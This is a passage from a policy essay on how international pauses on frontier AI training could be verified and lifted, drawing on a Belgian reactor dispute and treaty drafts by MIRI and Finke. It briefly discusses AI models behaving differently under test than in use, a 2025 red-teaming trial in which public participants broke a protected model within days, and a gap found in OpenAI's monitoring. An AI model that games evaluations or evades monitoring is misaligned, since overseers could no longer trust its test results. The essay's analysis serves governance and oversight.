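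Secrecy makes all the rules harder to apply. Electricity data show whether a reactor is running, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is training a model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining its next model or will see when pretraining starts. Its author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A treaty could use the same incentive by requiring company directors to sign statements of dates and test results, with penalties for false ones. It would also need reviewers inside the companies, such as the evaluators with "employee-like access" whom Amodei wants the law to require.

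Germany was giving up nuclear power, so it had no reactor programme that could overtake Belgium's during a halt, whereas rivals in AI gain from each other's delays. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, a three-month foreign veto would use up between a quarter and half of the lead. Finke warns that an actor might spend money to keep a limit in place after AI development had become safe, or even cause incidents to stop it being relaxed. Rivalry also encourages a company to end its own halt too soon, and OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

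Unlike a steel bar, which breaks at the same load whether or not anyone is testing it, an AI model may behave differently in real use than it did in a test. Finke describes a 2025 trial that shows how much testing can miss. Paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

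The gap that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring is a similar warning. Both findings make a clean result weaker evidence that a run is safe, though neither shows a model deliberately behaving well because it is under test. For AI, the rule about later tests must therefore include continuous monitoring of the run, and someone independent must check that the monitoring works.

### Who lifts a halt in the treaty proposals

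Most work on international AI halts has concentrated on the restrictions, not on how they would end. Finke surveyed eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none set criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had served its purpose. They mainly cover how a single state can leave. Some AI proposals are equally vague about when restrictions would end. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, quotes one that would ban development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". That wording does not specify who decides what is adequate.

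The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to prevent the creation of AI much smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The halt could last for decades.

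An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could change these thresholds. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reserves the power to modify the agreement for the council's members. Scher and colleagues defend the council's small size, arguing that fewer parties can respond faster. If both members must agree, as seems likely, each could veto the other's restart. Unless the council admitted them, all other countries would be exposed to the risk without a vote, as Luxembourg and the Netherlands were.

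A version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives smaller states more of a role. Under its *Article IV*, a country that discovers a run above the threshold must halt it and report it to an international agency, the ISIA, and the run may resume only with the agency's approval. Two-thirds of the Executive Council could authorise exceptions for specific activities. *Article III* adds a conference of all members, each with one vote, that meets at least once a year and elects the council.

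A state that objected to a restart could speak at the conference, but the agency would not share information about declared runs unless it had found a violation. The state might therefore have to argue without the evidence, as the German experts did in early 2016. The conference considers compliance matters that the council reports to it, and a restart that the agency had approved would probably not be one. The draft protects better against secret restarts than against restarts that the agency wrongly approves.

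Finke proposes a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The governments would have the final say on these conditions, so that the organisation could not set rules that are too lax or too strict. If the governments could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

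Under the MIRI draft, the halt stays in place until the council changes it, so a state that wants to restart has to persuade the others. But Finke's plan requires agreement to extend the limit, so a state that wants it to end can refuse. Belgium's reactors needed approval to restart, but once FANC had given it, Belgium could refuse to extend the halt.

A pause could also be enforced through hardware. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to chips that can only run approved ones, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Some of them wrote in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that such a pause could last a decade or more. Once the old chips were gone, ending the pause would take time, because manufacturers would have to resume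 making training chips and companies would have to install them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, by Finke's account. Objecting states would have warning of a restart and time to ask questions, which Aachen did not have in 2015.

Finke would let a state leave the agreement in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, mainly in case a country outside the agreement started to catch up. Leaving would be a poor remedy for a state that objected to another's restart, because it would free the objecting state to train larger models but would not stop the other state's training run.
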